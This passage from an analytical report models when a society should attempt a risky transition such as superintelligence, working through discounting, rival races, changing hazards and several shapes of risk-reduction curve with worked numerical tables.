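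The benefits of the transition may also grow during the wait. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies an economy that can adopt a risky new technology one sector at a time while learning whether it will cause a disaster. The technology keeps improving whether or not anyone uses it, so a late adopter gets a better version. If people discount the future at 5 percent a year and the technology improves by 4 percent, a year's delay reduces the value of its later benefits by only about 1 percent. In this model, faster improvement eventually becomes a reason to adopt more slowly, because less is lost by waiting and a disaster does more damage when the technology is more powerful.

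This argument works only if the improvement continues without adoption. If the transition starts the growth, waiting a year postpones all of it, and the full discount rate applies. Superintelligence could fit either description, depending on how much of its benefit would come from research that people can do without it.

### Rivals who may go first

A society that waits may see a rival make the attempt first. Let λ (lambda) be the yearly rate at which this happens, and S<sub>R</sub> the rival's chance of success. One might add λ to δ, as if the rival's attempt were another kind of disaster. But the attempt might succeed. Waiting replaces the society's own chance S with the rival's chance S<sub>R</sub>, at the rate λ, so it costs λ(S − S<sub>R</sub>) a year. If life before the transition has no value, the condition becomes

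S′/S = δ + λ(1 − S<sub>R</sub>/S).

Suppose the society has an 80 percent chance of success and the rival moves first at a rate of 10 percent a year. If the rival's chance of success, S<sub>R</sub>, is also 80 percent, the threat adds nothing to the cost of waiting. If S<sub>R</sub> is 40 percent, the threat adds 5 percentage points a year, and if the rival is certain to fail, the threat adds the full 10. A more careful rival, with a 90 percent chance, would lower the cost of waiting by 1.25 points. Sharing safety research with a rival can therefore lower the cost of waiting, because it raises S<sub>R</sub>. With a positive κ, the condition is S′ = δ(S − κ) + λ(S − S<sub>R</sub>).

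In this calculation, a rival's success is worth as much as one's own. A company or government that would gain less from a rival's success should reduce S<sub>R</sub> in proportion. The reduction can be large enough to lead each competitor to make the transition much earlier than would be best for everyone.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models an extreme case, a race to deploy artificial general intelligence in which the loser gets almost nothing. A catastrophe would hurt both players equally, whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out when a player compares going first with letting the other go first. Making the catastrophe worse therefore gives neither player more reason to wait. In this report's terms, S<sub>R</sub> is close to zero for each player, so nearly all of λ counts as a cost of waiting, though the same rivalry might add nothing to that cost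 for society as a whole.

The cancellation requires a winner who takes nearly everything and a rival who will go ahead if the player does not. Tan contrasts this with an earlier model in which the players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. One of Tan's remedies is to make the winner share the prize, which reduces the loss from coming second.

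The formula also treats λ as fixed, although a rival may slow down if it sees others do so. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this. In its model, two firms choose when to stop developing a technology, instead of when to launch it. Continued development brings profits but creates a hazard of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The hazard lasts until both have stopped, and neither can restart. A firm that expects its rival to stand still should continue while its profits grow proportionally faster than the disaster hazard. This comparison has the same form as S′/S = δ, except that development creates the hazard and stopping can end it.

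A firm that stops alone gives up further growth in profits, but its rival keeps the hazard going. Waiting in the timing problem likewise does not avoid a catastrophe that the rival is just as likely to cause. Fudenberg and Koh find that if each firm immediately sees when the other stops and knows that the other is rational, the race stops by the point at which a firm would stop if its rival stood still. Both may keep racing until disaster strikes if news of a stop travels very slowly, or if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop. Faster detection usually helps, but it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

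Sometimes a rival acts more like a deadline than a steady yearly risk. Gan lets the leading AI company reach each stage of development at most 12 months late. This limit is based on an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Such a rival doesn't make waiting any worse until the lead runs out, but may then make it much worse. Bostrom considers this kind of pause relatively attractive because it is self-limiting, but he thinks any developer's current lead is a few months.

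### Hazards that change during the wait

If the background hazard falls during the wait, there can be two locally optimal waiting times even when the transition risk falls with diminishing returns. Suppose the transition risk is p(t) = 0.5e<sup>−0.1t</sup>, and the background hazard is 5 percent a year for ten years and 0.1 percent a year afterwards. Assume also that there is no discounting and that life before the transition has no value.

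| Date of attempt | Chance of surviving until then | Chance of success | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100% | 50% | 0.500 |
| Year 4 | 82% | 67% | 0.544 |
| Year 10 | 61% | 82% | 0.495 |
| Year 39 | 59% | 99% | 0.583 |

The proportional gain from another year of preparation falls to 5 percent around year 4, the first local optimum. From then until year 10, each further year of preparation adds less than the danger takes away. The danger then nearly disappears, and waiting is worthwhile again until the gain falls to 0.1 percent around year 39. The later date is slightly better overall. If the dangerous period lasted twelve years, the later plan would be worth about 0.53, and the society should make the transition around year 4.

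A society that has survived most of the dangerous period has a stronger reason to keep waiting, because the danger it has already come through no longer counts against waiting. In year 8 of the original example, an immediate attempt has a 78 percent chance of success, while waiting until year 39 offers an overall chance of 87 percent.

The death rate for existing people could change sharply if medicine improved or the world became more dangerous. Bostrom calculates the best length for a pause once superintelligence is technically possible, under several sets of assumptions. With an initial risk of 80 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent, the best pause is 6.3 years at today's death rate. It shrinks to 2.6 years if the death rate doubles, and grows to 18 years if the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 a year. If the discount rate is also lowered to 1.5 percent, the best pause at that low death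 rate is almost 34 years.

People could take such a change into account before it happened. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90 percent within five years. Waiting fifty years for a safer transition would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now, so people might reasonably choose the longer wait.

The present age of the population has a similar effect. In the example where the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5 percent gives a best wait of 9.4 years. If about 1 percent of existing people died each year during the next two decades instead, and nothing else changed, the best wait would be about 17 years.

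### When technology alone sets the hazard

So far, the hazard has depended on the date. Trammell and Aschenbrenner first consider a hazard that depends only on how advanced technology is, and their conclusion seems to rule out delay as a way to reduce risk. As a civilization develops, it passes through each level of technology in turn. The danger at each level is the yearly hazard multiplied by the years spent there. If a range of technology carries a hazard of 1 percent a year, a civilization that crosses it in twenty years accumulates a total hazard of 0.20, while one that crosses it in ten accumulates 0.10.

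Faster progress can raise the hazard for a while by bringing dangerous technologies sooner. But if advanced technology eventually makes the world safe, moving faster lowers the total danger. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Halting progress permanently would keep the hazard from ever falling. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a world set back to 1924. Its hazard might be lower at first, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

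The benefit of moving faster can be small. In their simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that richer societies spend more on safety, so the hazard rises for about 25 more years and then declines. Jumping ten years ahead today would raise the chance of long-term survival from about 65 percent to nearly 66 percent. This result also assumes that governments choose safety policies well.

In the simplest version of the argument, safety depends only on the level of technology, so S cannot rise while technology stands still, and waiting has drawbacks but no benefit. The timing problem assumes instead that safety can improve while a dangerous technology is delayed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give an example in which safety measures improve over time, whatever happens to other technology. The hazard equals the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that is inversely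 proportional to the square of time. If technology grows more slowly than in proportion to time, the civilization has some chance of lasting forever, but if it grows faster than that, catastrophe is certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also study dangers that come from developing new technologies rather than from having them. If each experiment carries the same risk at any pace, doing the experiments sooner does not change the total risk. If doubling the speed of development quadruples the yearly hazard, development takes half as long but is twice as dangerous overall. If doubling the speed less than doubles the yearly hazard, going faster is safer. They therefore call the effect of acceleration on transition risk ambiguous.

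In Gan's model of an AI company, the value of a delay depends on what the company does with the time. Slowing development without doing more safety research spreads the same dangerous steps over more months, so the company is exposed to the danger of its existing systems for longer. If its research taught it nothing about safety, a pause would only add danger. But a month's pause at the start of the scenario lowers the total hazard even with the usual research effort, and lowers it by more than twice as much if the company moves its development computers to safety research.

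## Curves with diminishing returns

On the simplest curve with diminishing returns, preparation removes the same fraction of the remaining risk every year. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth a year, the first year's work removes 5 percentage points, the second year's 4.5 and the tenth year's about 1.9. Binder and Bostrom use this curve, which gives an exact formula for the best date, and Gan uses a closely related one.

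### The acceptable risk

On this curve, p(t) = p(0)e<sup>−rt</sup>, where r is the continuous rate of safety progress. (A fall of 10 percent over a whole year corresponds to an r of about 10.5 percent.) If life before the transition has no value, the [break-even success probability](#what-waiting-costs) κ is zero, and the formula for the risk at which the society should go reduces to

p = δ/(r + δ).

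This is the acceptable risk. A society whose risk is already at or below this level should go at once. Any other society should wait until its risk has fallen that far, which takes

t = (1/r) ln[p(0)(r + δ)/δ] years.

With an r of 10 percent and a δ of 1 percent, the acceptable risk is 1/11, or about 9 percent. A society that starts at 50 percent reaches that level in 17 years, and one that starts at 25 percent reaches it in 10. The initial risk affects how long a society should prepare, but not the level of risk at which it should attempt the transition.

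The less a society loses by waiting, the less risk it accepts, but the wait grows slowly as that loss, δ, falls. If r stays at 10 percent, cutting δ to a tenth of its value cuts the acceptable risk to about a tenth and adds only 22 or 23 years to the wait.

Gan applies the constant fraction to the transition's total hazard instead of its probability. The 75 percent chance of catastrophe in his main scenario corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39, because e<sup>−1.39</sup> is 0.25. A year of safety research at the usual level removes 64 percent of this hazard, which leaves 0.49, or a 39 percent chance of catastrophe. Removing 64 percent of the probability would leave 27 percent. At low risks, the two versions give nearly the same results. In Gan's version, with a constant background hazard, the society should make the transition when the total hazard has fallen to δ/r. With the same r and δ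 as before, this threshold is a risk of 9.5 percent instead of 9.1 percent.

Gan chose the 64 percent to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that a strict safety regime would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. He writes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

### Actors who accept more risk

In Binder's own example, the background extinction rate is 0.1 percent a year and the transition risk falls by 10 percent a year, so the acceptable risk is 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent. He was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. With the same background rate, if the transition risk falls by only 3 percent a year, the acceptable risk is above 3 percent.

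He worried more about actors concerned with their own survival. A government that might be destroyed in a nuclear war faces a higher hazard than humanity does, because humanity could outlive the government. If that government's hazard is 1 percent a year, it will accept a transition risk of about 9 percent, roughly nine times the level that is best for humanity.

Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique can increase the danger to humanity. Suppose the risk is 12 percent, and a new technique would cut it to 8 percent. The government would have held back at 12 percent but goes ahead at 8 percent, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was close to 1 percent. Binder calls this a risk compensation effect, a term that usually describes people who respond to a safety measure by behaving less carefully, such as drivers who speed up once they wear seat belts.

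The argument needs a further assumption, because the government will not hold back for long. At 10 percent progress a year, the risk falls from 12 to 9 percent in less than three years even without the technique. The government then goes ahead, at a higher risk than if it had received the technique. Secrecy helps only if something else might stop the government during those three years, such as a treaty that makes everyone wait until the risk falls to 1 percent.

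With Binder's background hazard, humanity's overall chance of success is about 97 percent under such a treaty, even without the technique. It is 92 percent if the government goes ahead now with the technique, and 91 percent if it goes ahead later without it. Given these estimates, secrecy is better only if the chance of getting the treaty in time is above about 23 percent.

### Slow progress and fast progress

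Slower progress does not always mean a longer wait. The next table shows the best plans for a society with an initial risk of 50 percent and a δ of 1 percent.

| Rate of progress, r | Acceptable risk | Best wait | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | None | 0.50 |
| 2% | 33% | 20 years | 0.54 |
| 3% | 25% | 23 years | 0.60 |
| 5% | 17% | 22 years | 0.67 |
| 10% | 9% | 17 years | 0.77 |
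| 50% | 2% | 6.5 years | 0.92 |

Faster progress lengthens the wait by lowering the acceptable risk, because each further year of preparation achieves more. It also shortens the wait by reducing the time needed to reach any given level of risk. The first effect is stronger when progress is slow. At an r of 1 percent, a year of work raises the chance of success from 50 to about 50.5 percent, which only just makes up for the loss from a year's delay, so there is no reason to start waiting. When progress is fast, the second effect is stronger because the society soon has little risk left to remove.

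The wait is longest when r is 3.3 percent. It is then about 23 years, a third of the 69-year limit that holds for every shape of curve. The longest possible wait is about 8 years if the initial risk is 20 percent, and about 61 years if it is 90 percent.

The best wait can therefore be short whether a society's prospects are good or bad. The society with very fast progress makes the transition after six and a half years because the work is nearly finished, and its plan is worth 0.92. When progress is very slow, preparation is not worth the time, so the society makes the transition at once, with a plan worth 0.50.

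Slower progress shortens the best wait only if the society would already have a reasonable chance of success today. Tan assumes that deploying artificial general intelligence with no safety research would almost certainly fail, and that more time spent on research raises the chance of success. If the risk falls exponentially from 100 percent, going today is worth nothing, and slower progress always means a longer wait. With a δ of 1 percent, the best wait is 24 years at an r of 10 percent and 69 years at an r of 1 percent, and it approaches 100 years as r approaches zero.

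### Bostrom's delays

Bostrom calculates the best delay for existing people, who die at a rate of 2.5 percent a year. These are his results in years, without discounting. The column of acceptable risks comes from his formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Acceptable risk | Initial risk 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | Now | Now | Now | Now | Never |
| 0.1% | 93% | Now | Now | Now | 16.9 | 58.1 |
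| 1% | 69% | Now | Now | 14.3 | 31.4 | 35.5 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

One entry differs from the published version, which gives 14.3 years for an initial risk of 95 percent and yearly progress of 1 percent. That cannot be right, because it is the same wait as for an initial risk of 80 percent, and a society that starts at a higher risk needs longer to reach the same level. The formula gives about 31.4 years. A reader who re-coded the model reported the error and the same corrected figure in a comment on Bostrom's online version.

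In the 50 percent column, the wait rises and then falls as progress gets faster, as in the previous table. In the 99 percent column, the wait gets longer as progress slows, except when progress stops altogether, because a society with a 1 percent chance of success has almost nothing to lose by preparing. Bostrom concludes that long waits make sense only if the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible, and that the best delay is otherwise modest, typically less than ten years.

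That conclusion depends heavily on the 2.5 percent death rate. The reader who found the error also objects that the model's best date often comes while the risk is still high. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best date is after about nine years, when the risk is 32 percent, although waiting a few more decades would remove most of the danger. With a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, which is closer to humanity's own, the same formula puts the best date at about 64 years, when the risk is below 2 percent.

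### Straight lines and power laws

If the curve is a straight line, preparation adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of success every year until the line ends. McAleese's guess about AI safety research has roughly this shape, although there are [reasons to doubt it](#evidence-about-real-curves). If the slope of the line is b, the condition becomes b/S = δ, and the society should go when its chance of success reaches b/δ. If the line never gets that high, the society should go when the line ends.

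Take a society with a 50 percent chance of success and a δ of 1 percent. If preparation adds half a percentage point a year or less, the society should go at once. At 0.6 points a year, it should go when its chance reaches 60 percent, after about 17 years. At 0.8 points, it should go at 80 percent, after 37.5 years. At 1 point, it should wait 50 years, until success is certain. At faster rates, it should also wait until success is certain, because the chance of success cannot exceed 100 percent and the proportional gain therefore never falls below δ. The wait gets shorter as the rate rises, and at 2 points a year it is 25 years.

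Progress can also slow down more than it does on an exponential curve, where every halving of the risk takes equally long. On a power-law curve, each halving takes longer than the one before. If p(t) = p(0) × 10/(10 + t), for example, the risk halves in the first 10 years, again in the next 20, and again in the 40 after that. A year's work removes about a tenth of the remaining risk at the start, but only about a twentieth by year ten and a fiftieth by year forty.

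If the initial risk on this curve is 50 percent, the best date solves the quadratic equation

(10 + t)² − 5(10 + t) = 5/δ.

With a δ of 1 percent, the best delay is 15 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 20 percent. The table compares this curve with an exponential curve that starts at the same risk and falls at the same initial rate of 10 percent a year.

| Waiting cost rate, δ | Exponential: best wait | Risk then | Power law: best wait | Risk then |
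|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 9 years | 20% | 7 years | 30% |
| 1% | 17 years | 9% | 15 years | 20% |
| 0.1% | 39 years | 1% | 63 years | 7% |
| 0.01% | 62 years | 0.1% | 216 years | 2% |

The society on the power-law curve goes a little earlier than the one on the exponential curve when the loss from waiting is large, because its progress slows down sooner, but much later when the loss is small. On the exponential curve, almost no risk remains after 60 years, so there is no reason to wait longer even if the loss from waiting is very small. On the power-law curve, there is still risk worth removing after a century. As δ falls, the wait on this power-law curve grows roughly with the square root of 1/δ, while the wait on the exponential curve grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

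People who count only existing lives can largely ignore which curve is right, since it changes their best date by about two years. For people who take the impersonal perspective, it can matter more than anything else in the model. The two curves are almost identical for the first few years, so the society could learn little from its early progress about which one it was on.

### The cost of missing the date

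A society that misses the best date by a few years loses little, because near that date the gain from another year of preparation nearly equals the loss from waiting. On an exponential curve, an error of x years reduces the plan's value by a fraction of about ½δ(r + δ)x², so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss.

With an initial risk of 50 percent, an r of 10 percent and a δ of 1 percent, the best date is in year 17. Making the transition five years early reduces the value by 1.7 percent, and making it five years late reduces it by 1.1 percent. For errors of ten years, the losses are 8.5 percent if early and 3.8 percent if late. Making the transition today loses 35 percent. Going early loses more because the risk is still falling quickly then, while each year of delay past the best date loses at most δ.

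Whether 1.7 percent is small depends on what is at stake. If all of δ is background hazard, going five years early lowers the overall chance of success from 76.7 to 75.4 percent. This is as bad as adding 1.3 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, which few people would call negligible in any other setting. But the best date depends on rough guesses about r and δ, so there is little point in calculating it to the nearest year.

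The same flatness lets people who care about different losses compromise while each gives up little. The reader who corrected Bostrom's table also calculated how long existing people could wait if they gave up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent and yearly progress of 10 percent, the best wait for existing people is 8 months, and their life expectancy is then 1,120 years. If they accepted 1,008 years instead, they could wait 11 years, which would lower the transition risk from about 19 to about 6 percent. The same 10 percent sacrifice lengthened every delay in the table by at least four years, and many by ten to twenty.

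Missing the best date matters more when the curve has a corner. On the straight line that reaches certain success in year 25, going five years early loses about 5.4 percent and going five years late loses 4.9 percent, several times as much as on the exponential curve. Progress on the straight line continues at full speed until year 25 and then stops, so there is no period in which the gain and the loss from waiting are nearly equal.

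### Whether the delay would repeat itself

The same reader raised another objection, which would apply to any plan to wait. The average living person will have about 40 years left next year, just as this year, because new people are born as others die. If a three-year delay is best under the model now, it seems that a three-year delay would be best again next year, and the transition would never happen.

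The objection leaves out the fall in risk during the wait. Under the formula, the society should make the transition when the risk reaches a fixed level, which depends on the death rates and the speed of progress, both held constant in the model. Each year of preparation brings the society a year closer to that level. In the earlier example, where the best wait is 17 years, the risk falls from 50 to 30 percent in the first five years. If the society then repeats the calculation with 30 percent as its initial risk, the best wait is 12 years.

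The result does not depend on the exponential curve. Seen from the start, the first five years of danger and discounting reduce the value of every later date in the same proportion. So if a society survives those years, the date that was best at the start is still best.

Population turnover does matter in a more realistic model, where death rates rise with age. The original population would grow more impatient as it aged, but a society that recalculates each year for everyone then alive always includes new young people, who are less likely to die while waiting. It may therefore make the transition later than the original population would have wanted. It will still make the transition, because the risk keeps falling and eventually becomes low enough for a younger population to accept.

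Researchers could delay again and again if the estimated risk stopped falling. They might solve some problems every year but discover as many new ones, so that their estimate stays at 50 percent. If each year they expect fast progress to begin the next, they will keep postponing the attempt. Once they recognize the pattern, they should conclude that r is close to zero. Unless life before the transition is nearly as good as life after it, the acceptable risk is then very high, and according to the formula they should stop waiting.

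Bostrom grants in a footnote that real decision-makers might procrastinate even so, because people often discount the immediate future far more steeply than the distant future. His example is someone who has decided to swim but hesitates at the edge of the cold water, as if discounting the future by 50 percent a minute. When the date of the transition arrived, people might likewise decide "not today", and do the same on every later date.

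The same thing could happen without such inconsistency if the people in charge were never very old or very sick. They might prefer to wait for decades, and by then a new group with its own reasons for delay might have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he worries more about a world where a single dominant actor or an international body controls the date.

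## Curves that level off above zero risk

On an exponential curve, enough preparation removes nearly all of the risk. But some transitions may carry a danger that no preparation can remove, in which case the transition risk falls toward a floor, f, instead of toward zero. For example, even the best surgeon loses some patients, and nobody can fully test a geoengineering project without changing the whole climate. A floor can also appear when people do not know which curve they are on and [average the possibilities](#choosing-a-date-when-the-curve-is-uncertain).

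The simplest curve of this kind is

p(t) = f + (p(0) − f)e<sup>−rt</sup>.

The removable risk is the part of the risk above the floor, p − f. Each year of preparation removes the same fraction of it and leaves the floor unchanged.

### Removable risk and the best date

Suppose first that life before the transition has no value, so the [break-even success probability](#what-waiting-costs) κ is zero. Since only the removable risk falls, the chance of success grows by r(p − f) a year. Setting this equal to the loss from waiting, δ(1 − p), gives the total risk at which the society should go:

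p = (fr + δ)/(r + δ).

If f is zero, this is the acceptable risk on an ordinary exponential curve. The best wait is

t = (1/r) ln[(p(0) − f)(r + δ)/((1 − f)δ)] years.

The table shows the results for an initial risk of 50 percent, an r of 10 percent and a δ of 1 percent.

| Floor | Removable risk today | Best wait | Removable risk then | Total risk then | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
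| 0% | 50% | 17 years | 9% | 9% | 0.77 |
| 20% | 30% | 14 years | 7% | 27% | 0.63 |
| 40% | 10% | 6 years | 5% | 45% | 0.51 |
| 45% | 5% | None | 5% | 50% | 0.50 |

The chance of success today is 50 percent in every row, so waiting initially costs the society half a percentage point of success a year whatever the floor. The gain from waiting is what changes. Preparation initially removes 5 points of risk a year if there is no floor, but only 1 point if the floor is 40 percent. At 45 percent it removes half a point, which just matches the loss. This is the critical floor, and at any higher floor the society should go at once. In general, the critical floor is

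f = p(0) − δ(1 − p(0))/r.

If δ were 0.1 percent, the critical floor would be 49.5 percent, so preparation would be worthwhile even if it could remove only one of the 50 percentage points of risk.

In this table, more irreducible risk means less preparation. An attempt today carries a 50 percent risk whatever the floor, and a higher floor leaves less of that risk for preparation to remove.

Discovering an additional danger is different. Suppose the society starts with no floor and then learns of a separate danger that would ruin 20 percent of attempts at any date. Its risk today rises to 60 percent. But its chance of success falls by a fifth at every date, so the proportional gain from waiting stays the same, and so does the best wait of 17 years. The rule for the best date can be rewritten to show this:

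(p − f)/(1 − f) = δ/(r + δ).

The left side is the chance that the removable danger causes a failure if the unavoidable one does not. The society can ignore the unavoidable danger and apply the ordinary rule to the removable one.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses the same curve with money in place of time. In its main case, AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction over the next decade, and unlimited spending could remove half of that risk. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of national income a year on reducing it. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, the best share falls to 5.9 percent, and if it could remove only about a tenth, the best share is zero. Jones assumes that AI will be developed, so his model doesn't consider refusing the technology, even when the floor is so high that safety spending isn't worthwhile.

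A floor could also make a fixed limit on danger impossible to meet. In Gan's model, enough research can always halve the hazard again. Without protection, the most advanced system in his main scenario would exceed his monthly limit by a factor of 57. Bringing it under the limit takes 5.8 halvings, or at least 17 months with all of the company's computing power devoted to safety. If research could never remove the last 2 percent of that hazard, the system would stay above the limit however long the company delayed.

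### Floors and the option of never going

If life before the transition has value, the society can also choose never to go. The best wait, provided that 1 − f is above κ, becomes

t = (1/r) ln[(p(0) − f)/(1 − κ − f)] + (1/r) ln[(r + δ)/δ].

The first term is the time at which the chance of success passes κ. If the chance is already above κ today, the term is negative, and its size is how long ago the curve would have passed κ if extended backward. The second term does not depend on the floor, and it is 24 years with the same r and δ as before. The best date is therefore always 24 years after the chance of success passes κ, or today if those 24 years are already over.

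A floor can either shorten or lengthen the wait. For a given risk today, a higher floor makes the success curve flatter, so the curve crosses κ further from the present. If today's chance of success is above κ, the crossing moves further into the past and the best date comes sooner. If it is below κ, the crossing moves further into the future and the best date comes later. If it equals κ, the best wait is 24 years at any floor below today's risk.

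Suppose κ is 60 percent and the other values are unchanged. The chance of success today is 50 percent, so going today is worse than never going. Without a floor, the chance passes 60 percent after about 2 years, and the best wait is 26 years. With a floor of 20 percent, the chance takes 4 years to pass 60 percent, and the best wait is 28 years. With a floor of 30 percent, it takes 7 years, and the best wait is 31 years. With a floor of 40 percent, the chance approaches 60 percent but never exceeds it, so it is best never to go.

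Never going is best when preparation cannot raise the chance of success above κ, meaning that 1 − f is at or below κ. If a society's chance is already above κ today, never going cannot be best. When 1 − f is close to κ, the choice between a long wait and never going matters little. With a risk floor of 39 percent, for example, the best wait is 48 years, but the eventual attempt adds less than 1 percent of the value of a successful transition made today.

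In Bostrom's model, the risk falls to zero, so any steady progress eventually makes launching superintelligence better than never launching it. If the risk has a floor above zero, launching may never become the better choice. In the next table, the initial risk is 50 percent and the part above the floor falls by a tenth each year. The waiting times without a floor are Bostrom's.

| Floor | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait, 3 percent discounting |
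|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 20% | 6.7 years | 12.2 years |
| 30% | 4.2 years | 13.4 years |
| 40% | Now | 18.5 years |
| 45% | Now | Never |

Without discounting, κ is only 2.9 percent, so a higher floor shortens the wait. At a discount rate of 3 percent, κ is 56 percent, which is above today's chance of success, so a higher floor lengthens the wait. Two people who agree that 45 percent of the risk is irreducible but discount the future differently could therefore disagree about whether superintelligence should come immediately or never. If they both thought the risk could fall to zero, their preferred dates would differ by only two years.

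### Why early progress hardly reveals a floor

A society can learn little about the floor from its first years of preparation. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls toward a floor of 20 percent, with an r of 10 percent. Compare this with the power-law curve

p(t) = 0.5/(1 + t/25)<sup>1.5</sup>,

which keeps falling toward zero at a slowing rate. After five years, the risk is 38.2 percent on the curve with the floor and 38.0 percent on the power-law curve. After ten years, the figures are 31.0 and 30.2 percent. Yet the two curves can call for very different waits, shown here for a κ of zero.

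| Waiting cost rate, δ | Floor of 20%: best wait | Risk then | No floor: best wait | Risk then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 6 years | 36% | 7 years | 35% |
| 1% | 14 years | 27% | 18 years | 22% |
| 0.1% | 36 years | 21% | 75 years | 6% |

As in the earlier comparison of exponential and power-law curves, the choice of curve hardly matters if the loss from waiting is large. If the loss is small, the best wait is about twice as long on the power-law curve as on the curve with the floor. The difference is greater still if life without the transition is nearly as good as success. With a κ of 85 percent and a δ of 1 percent, the society should wait about 77 years if risk follows the power-law curve, but should never make the transition if risk follows the curve with the floor.

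Researchers who train language models face the same difficulty with much better data. A model's prediction error falls as the model and its training data grow, and researchers usually describe this curve as a power law above a floor. They fit it to small models to predict how large ones will perform. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of such measurements and looked for curves that fitted each set at least as well as the one from the standard procedure. The curves' estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given level of error differed by factors of 14 to 146, partly because the standard procedure had not found the best fit. But in an artificial example, the estimates from two curves, both within 1 percent of the best possible fit, still differed by a factor of 75.

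The floor is especially hard to estimate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to independent samples of small training runs. The curves agreed closely near the data, but their floors varied widely. They concluded that such estimates are "not reliable until the law begins to saturate", that is, until the curve visibly flattens.

A wrong estimate of the floor also distorts the estimated speed of progress. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the same set of measurements gave an exponent for how fast the error approaches its floor of about 0.048 with a low assumed floor and 0.074 with a high one. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two for a family of six models. In the timing problem, people who assume different floors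 would likewise infer different values of r from the same record of progress, and r also affects the best date.

Doctors face this problem when they try to estimate how many patients a treatment has cured. If some patients are cured, the share who remain free of the disease eventually stops falling. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, illustrate this with the 261 leukemia patients in one arm of a randomized trial. After seven years, the share who had avoided death, relapse and failure of the initial treatment had been level at about 33 percent for more than two and a half years. After one year, the curve was still falling, so if the trial had stopped then, the data could not have shown whether a patient who was still well had been cured or would relapse later. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues also describe a comparison of early and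 late results from six cancer trials. The early estimates of average survival sometimes differed substantially from the later ones, and nobody could have predicted in which direction.

People who judge by eye may also see a plateau too soon. Yuen and Musta (2024) warn in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* that this leads doctors to overestimate how many patients are cured. A society that mistook a slowdown in safety progress for a floor would make the transition too early if its chance of success was above κ. If its chance was below κ, it might wait too long or give up on a transition that further work would have made worthwhile.

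A society that waits until it can see the floor may wait too long. In the example with a 20 percent floor and a δ of 1 percent, the society should go in year 14, when 7 of the original 30 points of removable risk remain. The risk is then still falling by about 0.7 points a year, so the curve has not yet leveled off. If δ is 0.1 percent, the society has at least until year 36 to find out which curve it is on. By then the risk is 21 percent on the curve with the floor and 13 percent on the power-law curve. Even this gap of 8 points might be hard to detect, because a society that can attempt the transition only once has no failures to count, whereas doctors in a medical trial could easily detect such a gap by counting relapses.

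## S-shaped curves

When progress follows an S-shaped curve, as in [some records of software testing](#evidence-about-real-curves), the slow start can mislead a society as easily as a slowdown can. A society that looks only a year ahead might make the transition before the rapid phase begins. Whether it makes this mistake depends largely on its chance of success today.

### Curves that start near zero

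The standard S-shaped curve is the logistic curve,

L(t) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−k(t − m)</sup>).

It reaches 50 percent at the midpoint, m, where it also rises fastest. The constant k sets how steep it is. If the chance of success follows this curve exactly, so that S = L, its slope is kS(1 − S), and the proportional gain from waiting is

S′/S = k(1 − S) = kp.

The gain is k times the transition risk, so it falls whenever the risk falls. It can therefore equal the waiting cost rate δ only once, when the risk is

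p = δ/k.

If δ is smaller than k, the society reaches this level in year m + (1/k) ln(k/δ − 1). If that year has already passed, the society should make the transition immediately.

Suppose k is 0.5, the midpoint is year 20 and δ is 2 percent. The acceptable risk is then 4 percent, and the best date is year 26. Waiting is worthwhile even during the long early period when progress looks negligible. In year 10, another year of work raises the chance of success only from 0.7 to 1.1 percent, but that is a relative increase of more than half, and the society risks almost nothing by waiting because an attempt would almost certainly fail. At every date, comparing an attempt now with one a year later is enough to decide correctly whether to wait.

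The best date also changes smoothly with δ. It is about year 28 if δ is 1 percent, year 24 if it is 5 percent and year 23 if it is 10 percent. Two people whose estimates of the loss from waiting differ tenfold, at 1 and 10 percent, would choose dates only about five years apart.

### Curves with a raised start

The result changes if the society already has a fair chance of success. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the transition is easy enough to succeed without preparation. There is a 45 percent chance that success requires solving a hard problem, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt will fail whatever anyone does. If L(t) is the chance of having solved the hard problem by date t, then

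S(t) = 0.5 + 0.45L(t).
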